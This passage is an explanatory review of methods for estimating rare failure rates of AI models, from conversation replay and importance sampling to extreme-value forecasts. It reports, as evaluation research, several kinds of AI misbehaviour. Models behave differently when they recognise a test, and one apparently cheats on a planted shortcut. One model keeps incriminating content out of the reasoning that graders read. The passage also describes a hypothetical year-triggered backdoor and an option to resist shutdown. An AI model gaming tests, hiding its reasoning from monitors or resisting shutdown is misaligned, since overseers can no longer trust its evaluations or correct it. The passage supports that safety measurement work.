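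| 95% chance of at least one | 3 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 233,000 |
| 99.5% chance of at least one | 5.3 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 132,000 |
| 99.5% chance of at least ten | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 35,000 |

Before release, a simulation with 200,000 conversations could meet the preregistered standard only for failures more common than about 1 in 10,000.

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. How much this rules out depends on whether ten examples are enough for the audit to notice a problem. The only supporting evidence is that when Williams and colleagues ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, it detected calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model and was fairly common. Even if ten examples are enough, a new failure slightly too rare to produce them could occur more than 28,000 times a day in a service with a billion daily messages.

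Replaying a million conversations will probably miss much rarer failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a million conversations have only about a 10% chance of containing one (1 − 0.9999999^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%), and a 95% chance would take about 30 million. Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could replay risky conversations more often and then correct for the uneven sampling.

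### Evaluation awareness

Real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as a test. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, may change how the model behaves. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether each transcript came from real use or a test. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and, separately, for any reasoning about oversight or grading, which they call metagaming.

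| | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

Many conventional tests contain obvious signs that they are tests, such as exam-style questions. When the model mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

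A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so an evaluator can't conclude that the model took a situation for real just because its reasoning doesn't mention a test. In eight of 15 sets of tests for deceptive or disobedient behaviour, the model never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning, although a separate copy of the model identified nearly every transcript as a test.

Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being tested matters, and the effect seems to differ between models. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents respond to warnings and restrictions in tests and in real use at OpenAI. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, with correct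 and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects.

A small experiment with an Anthropic model points the other way. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task with a planted shortcut. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and tested this line on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

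Conventional tests could therefore overstate or understate a model's failure rate, and developers do not always measure which they do. In another LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found that evaluation awareness affected a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Transformer reports that Apollo, an outside evaluator of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, saw low rates of misbehaviour but said they were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment because its evaluation awareness was high.

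Replay reduces this problem by removing most of the signs of a test. However, the measurements come from GPT-5.2, and a model better at detecting tests might pick up smaller differences between the simulation and the real service.

### Simulating tools for agents

Replay is harder for agents because a single task can involve hundreds of actions, such as editing files or sending network requests. The files and websites may have changed since the original task, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the response to each action.

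They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4. To make the invented responses realistic, they gave the simulating model four kinds of information:

- the original task record, so that an identical action could get an identical response
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run some commands
- a database of past actions and responses from other tasks
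- read-only access to network services

A model based on GPT-5.4 then read pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information, and 49.5% when it had all four kinds of information, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were also similar to the real ones. The original record is less useful when a new model approaches the task very differently, so the simulation may be least realistic for the models that differ most from their predecessors.

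OpenAI later used this method in the coding agent comparison described earlier, in which GPT-6 Astra had about half as many severe flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. The graders relied on the models' written reasoning to identify misbehaviour. OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, so part of the drop may come from failures the graders missed. OpenAI also cautions that the results come from its own employees' tasks and do not directly measure safety for outside customers.

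### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to make public. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of the conversations.

Predictions based on WildChat had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside auditors usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error for deception and similar categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant.

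Individual estimates can be far off even when the average error is small. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five OpenAI models, found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For six categories related to tool use, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the study had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting, so they are a poor substitute for long agent tasks.

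Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model judging whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This may be because ordinary conversations reveal something about a model's tendency towards serious failures, or because common, minor failures largely determine both rankings. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. They acknowledge that the judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

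Other researchers use WildChat as a sample of ordinary traffic without replaying it. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) checks 10,066 of the original replies with detectors for psychological risk factors, such as a chatbot's claims to be conscious. This shows how often the detectors flag replies from the older models, but it doesn't test whether replay can forecast a new model's behaviour. An auditor who found no failures in a sample of that size could conclude only that the failure rate was below about 0.03%.

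All the evidence on the accuracy of these forecasts comes from OpenAI, which holds the private conversations needed to check them. Williams and colleagues have encouraged other companies to test public data against their own traffic. In November 2026 the research organisation Transluce announced a six-week pilot in which its staff will work at OpenAI and assess the company's internal alignment evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the assessors will examine how well those evaluations capture behaviours such as deception, and will report to the public as well as the company.

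## Estimating failures too rare to sample

Evaluators can estimate the rate of a failure that is too rare to show up in benchmarks or replayed conversations. They collect examples from a source where the failure is common, then calculate how likely the model under test is to produce them.

### Importance sampling

The calculation is simplest for a single prompt, where the aim is to estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that one answer is a failure. Let p(x) be the probability that the model under test gives answer x, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is the combined probability of all the failing answers:

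failure rate = Σ p(x) × h(x)

Suppose the evaluator also has a less safe variant of the model, which gives answer x with probability q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the total unchanged:

failure rate = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The second sum is an average over the variant's answers, in which each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The evaluator can therefore draw n answers from the variant, add up these weights for the failures, and divide by n. The variant is used only for measurement, and users never see it. Kim and colleagues used the same correction for maths problems, but oversampled questions instead of answers.

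Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the evaluator can afford 500 answers. Ordinary sampling has a 95% chance of finding no failures. Its relative standard error, which is the standard error as a share of the true rate, is

√((1 − 0.0001) / (500 × 0.0001)) ≈ 4.5, or 450%

Now suppose the variant fails 10% of the time, and each failing answer is 1,000 times as likely from the variant as from the model under test. Every failure then has a weight of 0.001. The evaluator expects 50 failures in 500 answers, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, the correct rate. The relative standard error is

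√((1 − 0.1) / (500 × 0.1)) ≈ 0.13, or 13%

Ordinary sampling would need about 555,000 answers for the same precision.

### Why uneven weights spoil the estimate

In practice, the weights are never all equal. An answer's weight is the product of the ratios for each of its tokens, so small differences compound. If the model under test is 5% more likely than the variant to write each of 200 tokens, the answer's weight is about 17,000.

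Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into a part that comes from having few failures and a part that comes from uneven weights. Their result is equivalent to

relative standard error = √((1 − r + c²) / (n × r))

Here r is the variant's failure rate, and c is the standard deviation of the failures' weights divided by their mean. In the example above, c was 0.

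Suppose instead that the model under test fails in two ways, A and B, each at a rate of 1 in 20,000. The variant still fails 10% of the time, but 99% of its failures are of type A. Type A failures have a weight of about 0.0005 and type B failures a weight of 0.05. The formula gives c² ≈ 24 and a relative standard error of about 71%, compared with 13% before.

The errors are also lopsided. There is a 61% chance that 500 answers from the variant include no type B failures, in which case the estimate will be about half the true rate. A single type B failure adds 1 in 10,000 to the estimate, as much as the true rate itself. The method is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions is correct, but an evaluator who runs it once will usually get an estimate that is too low.

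A run without type B failures shows no sign of the problem. All its weights are equal, so the standard error calculated from the data is about 13%. The effective sample size, a common diagnostic, is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). This is highest when all the weights are equal, so the run would get a perfect result. The table shows how far the estimate can fall below the true rate, which is 1 in 10,000 in every row, if the variant practically never produces some of the failures.

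| Share of failures that the variant never shows | Likely estimate | Standard error calculated from the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 13% |
| 50% | 1 in 20,000 | 13% |
| 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 13% |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13% |

### Harmful answers on repeated tries

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. They first measured by brute force how often five open models gave harmful answers, drawing 10,000 answers to each request. They compared these rates with the single answer each model gave when it always chose the most probable next token.

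| Model | Requests answered harmfully on the single try | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling also changed which model looked safer. With few answers sampled per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 answers per request, it gave harmful answers to more requests than Qwen2.5-7B.

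The last column is very sensitive to mistakes by the language model that judged the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one flag even from a perfectly safe model. The result for Olmo-3-7B limits how much false flags can explain the other models' results. A false positive rate much above 1 in 50,000 would produce more flags than Olmo received, so false flags could account for most of Llama's 74.0% only if the judge wrongly flagged Llama's answers more often than Olmo's.

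With importance sampling, Angell and colleagues matched the brute-force rates using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The reduction was far smaller than in the ideal example, partly because real weights are uneven. The advantage over ordinary sampling was larger for rarer behaviour, including in further tests on flattery and invented facts.

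The evidence is weaker for the lowest rates because the brute-force figures are imprecise there. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 answers contains only one failure on average. The comparison also left out requests for which brute force found no failures. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would therefore be included only if its sample happened to contain a failure, and its brute-force rate would then be at least ten times the true rate.

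Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated rate of harmful answers. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. Direct sampling confirmed that the worst rewordings quickly produce harmful answers, but it can't confirm the estimate of 1 in 8 million, which could be too low if the variant missed some kinds of harmful answer. Either way, the rate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate across the many wordings that users will choose.

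The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside auditors of commercial models rarely have. The experiments covered single questions and models that don't reason before answering. To apply the method to a whole conversation, the evaluator would also have to simulate the user's replies.

### Extrapolating from blends

An alternative, logit-path extrapolation, blends the model under test with a less safe variant. The evaluator measures the failure rate at several blends where failures are common, then extends the trend to the model under test alone. Below a failure rate of about 50%, the logarithm of the rate has tended to follow a straight line as the blend changes.

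Suppose a blend with 60% of the variant fails 10% of the time, one with 50% fails 3.2% of the time, and one with 40% fails 1% of the time. Each 10-point drop in the variant's share divides the failure rate by about 3.2. Extending this trend four more steps, to 0% of the variant, gives an estimated failure rate of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, for the model under test.

In a test on one small model, Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. The task was to take harmful requests the model had never complied with in 100 tries and identify those it would comply with at least once in 100,000. The measure of success was AUC, which depends only on ranking, so the result doesn't show that the estimated rates were accurate. The method also did better than importance sampling, but the version of importance sampling tested was simpler than the one Angell and colleagues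 used.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reduced the number of blends that need grading to one. The share of failures at that blend gives one point on the line. The method uses the token probabilities of each failing answer to calculate how quickly that answer would become rarer as the blend changed, and the average of these rates gives the slope. It chooses the blend using only ungraded answers, so this step requires no extra grading.

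The method was tested on versions of Qwen3-8B trained to write secure code, where a failure was a program with a security flaw. For 37 of 41 failure rates, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. Measuring such rates directly can take hundreds of thousands of answers, whereas each graded batch contained 1,024. The tests covered only short coding tasks and one family of models, so the method may be less accurate for long conversations.

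The line may not stay straight. In the example with three blends, if the rate fell by a factor of 4 instead of 3.2 at each of the last four steps, the true rate would be about 1 in 26,000.

### When the variant fails differently

Reichherzer and colleagues also provide the clearest test of the main weakness of reweighting. For 12 failure rates on longer programs, they counted failures directly and checked what share of the failing programs appeared among the failures at the blend they had sampled. They then estimated each rate twice from the same batch, once by importance sampling and once by extrapolation. The table shows six of the 12, with each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 is a perfect result.

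| Direct failure rate | Failures also seen at the blend | Importance sampling | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 11 | 0.86 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| 0.11% | 61% | 4.56 | 1.26 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 1.32 | 5.03 |
| 0.019% | 97% | 1.08 | 1.88 |

In the first row, the model failed about once in 8,300 answers, but importance sampling estimated about once in 640,000. The 95% interval for that estimate was only 0.8% to 2% of the direct count, so an evaluator without the direct count would have thought the estimate was precise. A second version of importance sampling, which used a different blend, was almost as far off. In the second row, the estimate was 11 times too high, most likely because the sample happened to include one rare failure with a huge weight.

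Importance sampling worked well when the failures overlapped almost completely, as in the last row. It also worked well on a separate set of short expressions that could fail in only one way, where its typical error was a factor of 1.2 to 1.35. A chatbot can mishandle a person in crisis in much more varied ways, so low overlap is a serious possibility there.

An evaluator can sometimes detect the problem by comparing the two estimates. In the first row they differ a hundredfold, so at least one is wrong. But in the third row they differ only threefold, even though both are far too low.

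A moderate amount of ordinary sampling is a better check. A sample of 20,000 ordinary answers would contain 2.4 failures on average at the true rate in the first row, but 0.03 at the reweighted estimate. Even one failure would discredit the estimate, and at the true rate the chance of finding at least one is about 91%.

Evaluators can also calculate the probability of a known failing answer in both models. If its weight is very large, the variant rarely produces failures of that kind and the estimate probably leaves them out. This check can't find kinds of failure that nobody has seen.

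Yang and colleagues try to prevent the problem by refining the variant in rounds, each meant to make the event more common without concentrating the variant on a few ways of producing it. They tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Most of these events were the appearance of a particular token in a short text, because the true probability of such an event can be calculated from the model's token probabilities with little compute.

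For tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed less than 1/800 of the computing that ordinary sampling would need, including the computing used to prepare the variant. With 128 answers, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. These estimates are imprecise, but ordinary sampling of the same number of answers would almost certainly have found no instances.

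The advantage shrank for more complicated events. When three tokens had to appear in a set order, the method was at most 35 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. That maximum fell to 11 times when the tokens could appear in any order, because the variant had to cover every order. For a three-token sequence with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the method was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling, so it is worth using only for much rarer events.

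The refinement also needs a signal that guides the variant towards the event before any example has occurred. Yang and colleagues suggest using a step that the failure requires, such as a delete command for an agent that destroys important data. If the signal misses one route to the failure, the variant will probably miss it too, and Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights can't rule this out.

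### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting methods don't need a less safe variant. They write a tiny probability as a product of larger ones:

P(severe) = P(mild) × P(moderate, given mild) × P(severe, given moderate)

If three factors are each 10%, their product is 1 in 1,000, but the evaluator only has to measure probabilities of 10%. Engineers use a version of this method, called subset simulation, to estimate how often structures fail.

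*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, a tool that applies subset simulation to prompts. It measures extremely long answers and endless repetition, both of which waste computation. For long answers, it works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random and record the length of each answer.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest answers. The shortest of those answers sets the first threshold.
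3. Make small random changes to the kept prompts to produce 900 new ones, accepting a change only if the answer still meets the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with rising thresholds until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target length.

The table shows the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, with a target of 20,000 tokens.

| Length of answer | Share of prompts that passed the previous stage |
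|---|---|
| At least 878 tokens | 10% |
| At least 1,719 tokens | 10% |
| At least 8,118 tokens | 10% |
| At least 20,000 tokens | 33.5% |

Multiplying the shares gives 0.0335%, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 answers. Ordinary sampling would have found only one or two examples in that many. If the prompts at each stage were independent, the relative standard error would be about 17%, and ordinary sampling would need roughly 100,000 answers to match that precision. The real error is larger because every new prompt descends from one of the 100 that RareTrap kept.

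These figures do not measure how often the failures would occur in deployment, because the prompts differ greatly from what users write. RareTrap assembles each prompt at random as a string of 40 tokens, with the help of a small language model. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed the estimated rate of repetition for Qwen3.8-27B from 5.0% to 0.09%. Eshra and colleagues describe their results as reference measures for comparing models on the same prompts. They checked the estimates against ordinary sampling in only four cases, and the two agreed, but they do not claim the estimates are accurate for much rarer events.

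Because RareTrap needs only prompts and answers, outside auditors can use it on commercial models. However, splitting requires a score that rises gradually towards the failure. Length rises this way, but a reply that encourages suicide may have no milder versions leading up to it. If a model behaved normally until one specific trigger appeared, the score would stay flat and could not guide the search towards the failure.

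### Looking inside the model

All these methods have to produce at least one example of the failure. Wu and Hilton (2025) argued in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that this requirement is a fundamental limit. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input that produces a particular output is practically impossible. Estimating the probability of that output is still easy, because the function produces each possible output about equally often.

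*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk on the same research, describes a case closer to AI safety, in which a hypothetical model checks on every input whether the year is 2032 and misbehaves if it is. To trigger the failure, a tester would have to forge documents convincing enough to fool the model. Someone who could examine the model's internal calculations might instead find the check and estimate how often its conditions would hold.

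The Alignment Research Center illustrates how such an estimate could work. If a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each was active on 1% of inputs, the probability would be 0.01^20, or 1 in 10^40, which is far too small to measure by sampling. But this assumes that the features are independent. If they were always active together, the probability would be 1%. The independence assumption proved wrong for the separately written programs described earlier.

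To test the idea, Wu and Hilton used models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any chatbot. The prompts were random, but the model always answered with its most probable next token. They selected tokens that the model gave for between one in a billion and one in 100,000 prompts, and established the true rates with about 4 billion prompts. Each method was then limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the tokens even once.

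Their best method that used the model's internals split the final internal state for each prompt into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real states into more than 4 billion artificial ones. Combining them this way is valid only if the two parts are independent. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. In 2025 Hilton reported that methods based on searching for examples still performed better, and that the team had moved to theoretical work on simpler networks.

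*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) combined this approach with splitting. The method moves through possible internal states of the model in stages, each closer to producing the target token, so it never has to find a prompt that produces it. But it relies on a fitted distribution of internal states, and a poor fit can make the estimate far too low. In tests on the same small models, whether the method did better depended on how errors were scored.

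### Scoring the estimators

To compare estimation methods, researchers need known true rates and a penalty for each error. Squared error, the usual penalty, works badly for tiny probabilities. The table shows three penalties when the true rate is one in a million. Wu and Hilton used Itakura–Saito loss, which is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true rate and q is the estimate. Log error is the number of powers of ten between the estimate and the true rate.

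| Estimate | Squared error (in units of 10⁻¹²) | Log error | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 81 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 0.81 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Zero | 1 | infinite | infinite |

Squared error penalises an estimate that is ten times too high 100 times as much as one that is ten times too low, and it barely penalises an estimate of zero. This is the wrong way round for safety, because an estimate that is too low could lead to the release of a dangerous model, while one that is too high may lead to unnecessary testing or a delay. Itakura–Saito loss penalises low estimates more, but it can't compare methods that sometimes return zero, and importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

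Wu and Hilton handled estimates of zero by fitting a correction to each method's estimates, using the true rates of other tokens. In practice, an evaluator wouldn't know any true rates, so Parulekar and Liu designed a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero. An adjustable setting controls how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

When they penalised high and low estimates about equally, their own method had the lowest loss on two of the three models and tied on the third. When they penalised low estimates much more, the older method that recombines internal states did better, because its estimates tended to be too high. Wu and Hilton had found that importance sampling performed best, but here it did not without the correction for zeros.

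The average penalty can also mislead if a method occasionally produces an enormous overestimate, since a short trial may not produce one. Yang and colleagues instead repeat each estimate many times and report the log error that 95% of them stay within. A result of 1 means 95% are within a factor of ten of the truth. Any method that returns zero more than 5% of the time has an infinite error.

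## Forecasting a large deployment from a small test

An evaluator who knows the elicitation probability of every prompt in a test still doesn't know how the model will respond to the millions of other prompts that users of a large service will send. Some of those will be riskier than any in the test. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast how risky the worst of them will be. Their method relies on the observation that the highest elicitation probability tends to rise at a predictable pace as an evaluator tries more prompts, often long before any prompt produces a failure.

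### From ten prompts to a forecast

The method has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of prompts from the same source as the prompts that users will send.
2. Measure each prompt's elicitation probability p, from token probabilities, repeated answers or one of the cheaper methods in the previous section.
3. Keep the ten prompts with the highest values.
4. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
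5. Plot the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high against the score, and fit a straight line. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the share is 1/1,000 for the highest score, 2/1,000 for the next, and so on.
6. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as one in a million, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The double logarithm keeps every forecast between 0 and 100%. The score has no upper or lower limit, so any point on the line converts back into a valid probability. A straight line through the probabilities themselves would eventually pass 100%.

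To derive the forecasting formula, let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The fitted line is

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds, so that S(Q(n)) = 1/n. The logarithm of 1/n is −log n, which gives

−log n = a × Q(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−Q(n))). The final formula in Jones and colleagues' paper has log n − b, which does not follow from the line before it and should be log n + b. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses the correct sign.

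### A worked example

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest prompt has a probability of one in 10,000. These two points are enough to draw a line, although the real method uses ten. Between them, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the score follows a straight line, −log p keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

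| Number of prompts | −log p | Forecast p for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% |

Here a is about −5.68 and b is about −19.5. With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 10,000 prompts would be 99.4% instead of 0.2%. The published forecasts would be unlikely to have been accurate with that formula, so the error is probably only in the text.

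Small errors in the measured values grow as the line is extended. If the riskiest test prompt had an elicitation probability about a third as high, the forecast for a million prompts would fall from 6.5% to 1.3%. If it were three times as high, the forecast would rise to 20%. Fitting the line to ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it, and Jones and colleagues give no margin of error with their forecasts.

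### Three things to forecast

The same line yields three measures of risk in a deployment of n prompts:

- **Worst-prompt risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts. The forecast is Q(n), converted back into a probability.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The forecast is the value of S at the threshold's score.
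- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each prompt once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where p₁ to pₙ are the prompts' elicitation probabilities.

Worst-prompt risk matters most when people share or repeat prompts that produce failures. Someone who found a prompt with an elicitation probability of 6.5% would need about 15 attempts on average to get a failure. The forecast is a typical value, not an upper limit. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that even if the line is exactly right, the worst prompt in a large deployment has a 63% chance of being riskier than Q(n).

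Behaviour frequency measures how common reliably dangerous prompts are. In the worked example, about one prompt in 2.6 million would have an elicitation probability above 10%, and about one in 2.4 billion would exceed 50%.

Aggregate risk can be high even if each prompt looks fairly safe. Applying the line to all prompts in the example gives an average elicitation probability of about 1.3 in a million.

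| Number of prompts | Worst-prompt risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1 million | 6.5% | 74% |

More than 90% of the expected failures come from prompts rarer than 1 in 1,000. A test of 1,000 prompts would contain about one of these, so the aggregate forecast depends almost entirely on the unmeasured part of the line.

### Why the line might be straight

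The justification comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Averages of many measurements tend to follow a bell curve, whatever the measurements are. Similarly, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest of many values approaches one of three shapes. One has an upper limit, and another has a heavy tail, in which values far beyond the previous record keep appearing. The Gumbel distribution lies between them. In its tail, each equal step up in score divides the share of prompts scoring higher by about the same factor, which makes a straight line on the plot in step 5.

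Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape and support it by analogy with scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls predictably as developers train it for longer. Drawing more prompts and keeping the riskiest is, like training, a kind of search, so they expect similar regularity. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it.

Even with the right shape, the plot may not be straight over the measured range, because the theory describes the extreme end of the distribution and a small test may not reach it. For example, if scores follow a bell curve, their highest values approach the Gumbel shape, but the plot keeps bending downwards, so a straight-line forecast would overestimate the risk.

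### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for dangerous information. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions, then measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and compared the forecasts with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others.

They also tried a simpler method, a log-normal fit, which assumes that the scores of all the test prompts follow a bell curve, so it relies mostly on ordinary prompts instead of the riskiest ten. The paper reports the average errors in powers of ten, and the table converts them into factors.

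| Forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Behaviour frequency | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Aggregate risk | 19-fold | 330-fold |

The worst-prompt forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the test had 900 prompts and the deployment had 90,000. The line underestimated the risk less often than the log-normal fit did (34% of the time, compared with 72%), which is a considerable advantage for a safety estimate.

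An average error of 47-fold seems inconsistent with 72% of forecasts being within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least about 2,500 on average. Many of these large errors probably involved probabilities too small to matter, because the average error in percentage points was less than two.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, or of a keyword within it. This is quick to calculate from token probabilities, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words, as Angell and colleagues also note. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test that sampled 100 to 500 full answers to each prompt and checked them for the keyword. The worst-prompt forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for assuming that the deployment would contain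 nothing riskier than the test. However, a sample of 100 answers can rarely detect an elicitation probability far below 1%, so this test provides little evidence about forecasts that start from much rarer failures.

In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown. The prompts were 100,000 sets of instructions that gave the model different jobs and personalities. For single questions, the line's forecasts for the worst prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. Forecasts are most useful when no test prompt has made the misaligned option the more likely one, and in those cases the line was off by 14 points and the log-normal fit by 18. When Jones and colleagues combined ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well.

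The forecasts can also help red-teamers decide how to spend a limited budget. Jones and colleagues compared a cheap model that could write many attack prompts with a better one that could write fewer for the same money. Choosing by forecast identified the more effective option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

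All these results come from models released in 2024 and prompts that a language model wrote. The deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests. A service that handles a billion prompts a day receives a million times as many as a test of 1,000, and nobody has checked a forecast for a deployment that much larger than its test.

### When the forecast is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum derived the sources of error mathematically. Their first result is reassuring because the method overestimates risk on average, even if the true line is perfectly straight. The ten points never lie exactly on a line, and the fit treats their scatter as error in the share of prompts. Solving the fitted line for the score therefore gives scores that rise too quickly as prompts become rarer. With 44 test prompts and 891 deployment prompts, the average forecast would be right for a deployment about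 2.7 times as large. This bias could help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time.

But the forecast can be far too low if the test misses a rare mode, a small group of prompts on which failure is much more likely. Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature deeper down. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops suddenly, and measurements taken above that layer would not reveal the drop.

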